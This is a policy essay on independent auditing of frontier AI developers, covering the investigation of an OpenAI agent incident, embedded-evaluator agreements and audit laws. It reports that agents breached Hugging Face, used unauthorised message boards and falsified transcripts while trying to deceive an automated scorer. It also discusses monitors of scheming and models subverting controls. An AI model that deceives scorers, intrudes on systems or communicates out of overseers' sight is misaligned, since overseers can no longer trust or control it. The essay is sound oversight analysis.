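OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary. Such an attestation is useful because a company that makes a false one has told a specific lie, which an employee or a later investigator might expose. However, it covers only what the company did. Even if OpenAI's attestation was true, the transcripts were partly wrong, because the agents had falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of them while experimenting with ways to deceive an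 automated scorer.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish the general scope and terms of their work, and it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

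The authors edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. In a footnote, they explain that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

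The investigators' unusual candor in the footnote makes the report's factual findings more believable. It also shows that a developer can influence evaluators without threatening them. The investigators had no fee to lose, but they wanted developers to keep inviting outsiders in, and that was enough to affect what they wrote. In the earlier model, this kind of softening counts towards *s*, the chance that a finding stays out of the summary. Nobody can estimate *s* from the public version alone, but someone who could compare that version with the private report would learn a great deal about it.

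On 26 August, OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day the 91-page independent report came out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

### The September pledges

Both companies soon promised much more. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, Reuters reported, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

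Those phrases leave open whether a company that lets evaluators reach their own conclusions can still delete the supporting facts. If it does, readers will have an independent opinion they cannot check.

On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessments. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is sensible for weaknesses that an attacker could use. OpenAI also wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing began. This already departed from Altman's pledge, since employees, whose access is also limited, can usually follow a problem into a neighbouring team without renegotiating a contract.

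The same month, the evaluators published a letter asking for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Apollo Research made the most detailed argument for employee-equivalent access. It argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Hugging Face incident supports at least the first point, since an evaluator who waited for the finished product would have arrived too late. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked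 access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

### Who controls publication?

By October the two companies were negotiating with evaluators in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies had sought strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and were considering having their own employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

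Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

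The people who described the talks are anonymous and may have had their own reasons for speaking during negotiations. But Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry. They cause more trouble in an audit because, as another of Reuters' sources explained, the information a developer most wants to protect can be what readers need to judge a risk. For example, if a model learned to deceive because of how the company rewarded it in training, the evaluator would need to describe the reward to explain the problem, but those details are a trade secret.

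Anthropic's rule for new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's words. A company might reasonably check a newcomer's work for technical mistakes, but it doesn't need the power to approve that work, since it could publish a reply. The rule also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable until the company trusts them to publish freely.

Anthropic has chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced this in September, it said that what evaluators could access and how they would report were still being worked out. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty's reports could require Anthropic's approval.

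The proposed safeguards against leaks also have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is sitting beside them. A ban on working at two developers at once would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent evaluators from comparing companies directly. With so few qualified evaluators, each company would have to compete for them or do without.

Outsiders have nonetheless published significant findings about Anthropic. On 5 November METR released an assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI with little human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The report's release suggests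 that Anthropic probably could not block every awkward finding.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for disputed reasons. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings show the danger of self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he has reason to be suspicious of OpenAI, but he probably also knows more than most people about how employees experience such cases.

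Outsiders have trouble judging whether a dismissal like this was retaliation for raising a safety concern or a penalty for breaking a reasonable confidentiality rule, since either the company or the employee may misrepresent the reason. Both may affect colleagues in much the same way. An engineer who is unsure why three people lost their jobs will think carefully before telling an evaluator about a faulty safeguard, and an evaluator working under a contract has no power to protect them.

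### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California had sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September.

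OpenAI said that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These resources include versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The details vary widely among the four organisations. The details for Apollo and Transluce come mostly from their announcements, and those for METR and Goodfire come mostly from OpenAI's.

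| | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a later test of its monitors | Model internals, to monitor and debug training |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December | – | – |
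| Contact with staff | Employees authorised by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others | None mentioned in its announcement | – | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request | – | – |
| Attestation | Needed before publishing what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | None mentioned in its announcement | – | – |
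| Payment | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | None, under METR's standard policy | – |
| Publication | Two reports, including what Apollo could not assess | A report on released models only | – | Findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI also has general protocols on staff discussions, attestation, conflicts of interest and publication, so a rule may still apply to an assessor whose entry on a subject is a dash.

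Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can use relevant code, training records and saved versions of models. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it might reflect badly on the company.

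Apollo would find this promise difficult to enforce, because an embarrassing training record will usually also contain trade secrets. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public is the more practical protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions, so it can at least warn them when the public evidence is weaker than the evidence it saw.

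Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. OpenAI relies on such tests for much of what it says publicly about its models' alignment, so a flaw in them could undermine many claims. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and a handful of models. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree.

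**METR** has the least settled arrangement. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and had only preliminarily agreed to one of them, the test of its monitors. In October METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. However, METR would choose its own priorities within the training run and could look for failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. This matters because an evaluator who can only test claims the company has written will struggle to find problems the company has not thought of.

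**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is meant to help the developer rather than to assure outsiders, so it is not an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the term.

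### When evaluators need the company's confirmation

In August, OpenAI used attestation to vouch for evidence that the investigators could not fully check. Apollo's November agreement instead uses it to limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

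Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for logs that confirm it. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI could confirm the gap, say the engineer was mistaken, or decline to answer. If OpenAI declined, readers might learn that Apollo could not report something about monitoring, but not that the system had been switched off.

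Under the agreed rule, OpenAI can keep a true statement by several employees out of a report if Apollo has no other proof. The rule has some merit, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator who publishes rumors will not get much cooperation the next time. Presenting one engineer's recollection as established fact would also be unfair, but an evaluator could avoid that by saying how many people reported something and whether documents supported it.

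A refusal is still informative if Apollo says precisely what it was about. The rule then works like a marked redaction, and it would work better if Apollo always listed the attestations it requested and the answers it received. Transluce has similarly promised to report publicly which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

### Findings about unreleased models

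Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the most restrictive publication rule. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. If OpenAI's tests worked well on its released models and failed on a more capable internal one, the public report could describe only the success.

The restriction protects commercial plans, and a detailed description of an unreleased model's abilities could help competitors. But it excludes the models that outsiders know least about, whose internal use Apollo had identified as a source of severe risk. A brief statement of whether the results for internal models were better than, worse than or similar to the published ones would reveal much less than a full report and prevent the worst misunderstandings.

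An unredacted version of Transluce's findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee. This is an improvement on the August investigation, whose investigators said they settled redactions with OpenAI itself, but the final decision remains within OpenAI's own structure.

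### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says that the access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Critics say much the same of the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said it would be strange to call someone an employee if they could discuss company business only with approved colleagues.

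If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may be the most damaging restriction, because employees with worrying information are often not the ones a company would choose as contacts, and they have more reason to be cautious after the October dismissals. By contrast, any worker at an American nuclear plant can take a concern to a resident inspector privately.

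The missing messages also matter because, as Gomez and colleagues observed, internal messages are among the records that show whether staff follow the written procedures. OpenAI has a fair reason not to open all of its Slack, which also contains personal and commercial conversations unrelated to safety. But it could still let evaluators search the channels of the teams they are assessing.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often has to approve the individual evaluators as well. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, and the article gives the company little credit. Some vetting is unavoidable when evaluators handle unreleased models, and Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company could use one of these reasons to reject someone whose earlier work it disliked. An evaluation organisation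 could discourage this by publishing how many people the company had rejected.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, including those most important for checking key safety claims.

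This defence has some merit. Saved versions of unreleased models, raw chains of thought and records of training runs are far more than most evaluators had seen before, and they suit the questions that Apollo and METR are asking. But those questions all concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect misbehaviour. None of the four assessors has announced a plan to examine whether a thief could copy the weights or whether safety staff can stop a release. Examining either would require company records. An evaluator with employee-level access could look for those records, but these assessors would have to negotiate for them.

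Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because he thinks nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but he does not think they fulfil Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI cited its obligations under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, and he thinks this may mean the company is retreating from it. The pledge could still refer to a later stage. Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. By then, Transluce's first report should show which requests OpenAI refused during the pilot, and outsiders will be able to check whether the next agreement grants them.

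## Who must receive the findings under current AI laws, bills and accords?

Who may read an auditor's full findings depends on the law the auditor works under. Suppose an auditor finds that a frontier AI developer released a model without finishing a safety test required by the company's own published rules. In Illinois, the company might be the only party allowed to read the full finding. In the European Union, the evaluators would work for the European Commission and report to it. A bill before the US Congress would send the finding to a federal official and the company at the same time. None of these arrangements would routinely send it to a legislature.

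| | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor must see | Who gets the full report | What the public gets | What a legislature gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Unredacted material, under security rules | Developer | Redacted report | No right to the full report |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | – | – | The developer's own safety documents, with redactions | Yearly incident totals, and individual incident reports if officials choose |
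| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The audited company, if it wants an audit | Whatever the two agree | The audited company | Nothing about findings | Auditors' yearly reports on their methods |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | The developer's own safety documents | No audit findings |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents and the model, including source code | European Commission | No duty to publish the evaluation | General reviews of the law |
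| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Developer | All information reasonably necessary | Developer and probably a federal official | Summary and redacted report | No findings |
| FRONTIER Act, six-monthly assessment (proposed) | Developer, from licensed organisations | All information reasonably necessary | Developer and a federal official | Summary and redacted report | No findings, unless they lead to an emergency order |
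| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company | No legal requirement | No legal requirement | No legal requirement | No legal requirement |

### Illinois requires an audit but may not see all of it

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The state House passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to none, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. They apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

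A developer covered by the law must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework. An unfinished test would count against the developer if it had promised that test in its framework, but a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

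In Illinois, the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report, publish the report within 30 days and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer hires and pays the auditor, subject to rules on independence and payment described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see unredacted material under the developer's security protocols, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

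DLA Piper reads the law as giving no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. If that is correct, officials will have to judge whether the redactions are justified without seeing the redacted text. The Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law, could presumably demand the original in an investigation or lawsuit, but would need a reason to start one. If a company had redacted the paragraph about the unfinished test, the Attorney General would not see the most likely reason.

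An employee could still report concerns, because the law protects whistleblowers and requires developers to set up internal reporting processes for staff. It also exempts certain information from the state's freedom of information law, so a journalist may not be able to get what an employee or a company has told the agency.

### California and New York rely on what developers say

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resemble the Illinois law but do not require an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that audit proposals did not survive in either state. The law firm Akerman observes that neither law has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. A bill since proposed in the New York State Senate would provide for a "third party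 verifier", whom the developer would engage to check its compliance.

Without an auditor, outsiders would probably learn of the unfinished test only if an employee reported it or something went wrong. SB 53 protects employees who disclose serious risks, and the Attorney General can seek penalties from companies that break the law, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

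California's SB 53 does more than the Illinois audit to give legislators evidence. The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The office and the Attorney General may also pass on individual incident reports and employees' complaints, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Legislature can therefore lawfully receive a specific allegation about a named company, but only if those officials decide to send it. The Legislature also has no inspector to check whether the allegation is true.

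### What California's new auditors will tell the Legislature

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which regulate AI auditors rather than developers. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). These are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and no one is required to hire one.

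Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, but the report need not include what the IVO found at any company. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires only a summary of the IVO's standards and methods, changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to the information in its application.

Earlier drafts went further and would have required IVOs to tell the Legislature whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate for observed and potential risks, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final version is still of some use, since legislators can ask whether a method is sound without seeing secret results, as the governments on the IAEA's Board did. However, an IVO's first report cannot come until 12 months after its designation, which could easily mean 2029.

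AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, auditors must register before carrying out any audit the law covers. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The legislature also loosened the rules on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier draft would have barred an auditor from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law forbids seeking or accepting a job there only while taking part in the audit, according to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues had wanted waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

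SB 813 gives developers only a modest incentive to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An early draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Without that protection, a developer may worry that a plaintiff will obtain a critical report.

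### Europe's evaluators work for the regulator

The EU AI Act relies on the European Commission, rather than an auditor chosen by the developer, to check whether providers of *general-purpose AI models* (the Act's term for models such as those behind ChatGPT) comply. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed for this check. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

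The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses or gives false information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

In our example, the AI Office could ask for the test records and then run the missing test itself. The finding would belong to the Commission from the start, so the company could not edit it. The two articles provide less access to evidence about the organisation. They allow the AI Office to request documents and access to the model, and to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards, but they do not mention a right to enter its offices or interview its engineers.

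Article 78 restricts disclosure of the finding by requiring everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, as well as public and national security. The Act does not require the Commission to publish an Article 92 evaluation or send it to the European Parliament, which receives general reports on how the law is working. Members of the Parliament can question the Commission about an evaluation only if they know it took place.

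Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive records. It also protects the Commission from scrutiny if the Commission finds a serious problem and does little about it, as secrecy protected the Federal Reserve's supervisors before Silicon Valley Bank failed. A list of completed evaluations, without technical details, would at least help the Parliament know what to ask about.

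### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It is part of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors' text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill does not require Senate consent.

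The bill contains two separate audits.

| | Annual compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
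| Auditor | A competent third party without a federal licence | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Access | All necessary records, staff and systems, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking | All necessary records, staff and systems, with narrowly tailored security rules |
| Where the auditor sends the report | To the developer | To the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |

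The largest companies would need both. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the system that required "large frontier model developers" to hire IVOs for audits twice a year.

The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but it would be somewhat harder to pass with a weak framework because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework, so the report would cover our unfinished test. But to protect trade secrets and security, the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. An auditor working from memory may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

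The bill is inconsistent about who would see the full annual report. One provision would require the developer to send a redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General, who could also ask for access to the redacted report. Another would require a developer that redacts any publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The second provision probably covers audit reports, since the developer would have to publish them, but a company could argue that the first prevails because it is more specific. Adding one sentence to the bill before it became law would resolve the conflict.

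### Following a finding through an IVO assessment

The reporting rules for the IVO assessment are much clearer. The report must identify every failure or material weakness, recommend corrections, and describe any material limit on the IVO's access, such as a developer's refusal to release the test logs. The IVO's lead assessor must certify that the report omits no material information.

| Latest day | What happens to the finding |
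|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it will fix the problem |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the fix is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| 60 | If an official challenges a redaction on day 30, the Under Secretary rules on it |

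This timetable follows several of the rules that make a summary more trustworthy. The inspected company cannot delay the report or soften it before the regulator reads it. The company can reply only in a separate document. The IVO then judges the reply, so a vague promise to "review testing procedures" might not close the matter. A developer that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

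The public version may leave out only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or privacy. It must describe the nature of each omission and justify it. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the system, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad, and the Under Secretary can read the original. The annual audit has no such procedure.

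The developer has to publish only the IVO's regular reports, so the public may not find out if the IVO changes its mind between them. Suppose the IVO first reports that the safeguards are adequate, then learns two months later about the unfinished test and decides that they are not. It must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. The developer then has seven days to propose a fix, and the IVO has another seven to judge it. Meanwhile, the first report could stay on the company's website uncorrected for months. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation, but it would be safer for the bill to require a short public notice that an earlier finding no longer holds.

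It is also unclear whether state attorneys general are entitled to the unredacted reports. One provision lets those who opt in receive the IVO's reports, including supplemental ones, while another requires developers to send them the redacted version. Only the Under Secretary and the federal Attorney General have a clear right to the unredacted report and the evidence behind it.

### Who checks the IVOs?

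The developer would choose and pay its IVO, which is the weakness Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. The bill tries to compensate through licensing. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods, its experts' qualifications and its plan for checking that companies make corrections. The Under Secretary's rules would also require IVOs to disclose their sources of income.

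The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the failure and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer had not carried out.

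This last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to record the unfinished test, even if the client would rather it did not. It may also lead an IVO to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, leaving the Under Secretary to work out which ones matter. The threat of revocation is less credible if there are only two or three IVOs, since removing one could leave a major developer without an assessor.

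The bill protects an IVO from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing its licence would still be its main worry. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was merely careless would owe them nothing. The protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a small market.

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did it, this would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat. But the bill does not require re-checks, and an official with a limited budget might order them only after something had gone wrong.

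Even a diligent IVO would have trouble applying the bill's standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to weigh faster medical research, for example, against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. There is no settled way to do this, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A second opinion would therefore show little about whether the first IVO had been honest.

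### What Congress would learn

The FRONTIER Act would give Congress several regular reports, but none would include an IVO's findings about a particular company. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress an anonymised, aggregated summary of critical safety incidents each year. The GAO would report annually on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

Congress would receive much fuller information in an emergency. An IVO that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and individuals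 who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Within three days of issuing an order, the Secretary would have to send a copy to four congressional committees, with the reasons and any technical assessment, in a classified annex if necessary. The committees would also hear within seven days of the order ending or a court changing it. They could examine a decision to act fairly soon after it was made. But they would receive nothing if the IVO made a referral and the Secretary decided that no order was needed. The committees would arguably have more reason to ask questions in that case, and they could do so if they received a copy of each 72-hour referral.

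The bill exempts IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act. This would stop journalists and campaigners from obtaining them, but not congressional committees, because the Act does not authorise withholding information from Congress. A committee could request the report on the unfinished test, and subpoena it if necessary, but it would first have to suspect that the report contained something important.

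### Pre-emption and the argument over the bill

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. This displacement of state law by federal law is usually called *pre-emption*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, even though the word "new" could be read as sparing existing statutes. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

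Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, and the federal assessment would examine more than the Illinois audit does. But California would probably lose the incident reports that its officials can now pass to the Legislature. The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to the federal system but gives state legislatures nothing. California's register of auditors might survive because it places duties on auditors rather than developers, though a court could disagree.

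Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He argues that licensed IVOs can adapt their methods as AI changes, while technical standards written into a statute would go out of date. This is a good argument for leaving the methods out of the law, but it does not explain why the developer should choose the IVO. The non-profit Fathom, which developed and promotes the IVO model, also welcomed the bill. Fathom says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has an interest in seeing its own model succeed.

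The best objections concern pre-emption and the choice of auditor. States have legislated faster than Congress, and their laws would give way to a system that depends on a new federal office and on IVOs that do not yet exist. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the Californian senator who wrote SB 813, says in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that his state is taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling to do so". His complaint was about federal inaction, so he might welcome a strong federal law, but it suggests a fair test for pre-emption, which is whether the federal assessments are working. Congress could let state audits continue until they are. As written, the requirement to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, but the pre-emption clause has no such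 delay.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* considered having a public body appoint auditors, which would reduce the conflict of interest but could cause delays. The bill could, for example, let the Under Secretary assign a licensed IVO to each developer.

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its energy and science committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

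### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could have all three without any legislator reading an audit finding, and nobody could sue the company for redacting too much.

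The accord may still lead to better audits. OpenAI cited it in November when announcing its agreements with outside evaluators, and journalists and investors can compare a company's public promise with what it does. But a company and its auditor would probably settle the details of access and publication by contract. The federal government also has a framework for reviewing models, but it has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what reviewers must see or who receives their conclusions. Congress should ask for at least those parts.

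### Legislatures without an inspector's report

Legislators who do not receive an auditor's findings can question the company instead. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, and an Australian parliamentary hearing covered the company in October. Neither legislature had an inspector with a legal right to enter OpenAI and check its answers, and Australia's Inspector-General has no power over AI developers.

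Legislators have more information about the Hugging Face case than about most, because METR and Redwood's investigators had already published a report. Even so, legislators could check only some of the answers that OpenAI might give.

| Question about the breach | Evidence from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do between 26 June and 13 July? | The investigators' report, based on about 1,300 transcripts |
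| Did the agents collaborate? | The same report, including its analysis of their messages |
| When did the agents start using unauthorised message boards? | None: the investigators' terms excluded the earlier period |
| How well did OpenAI's safeguards work? | None: also outside the terms |
| Would the main model do it again? | None: the investigators could not run it |

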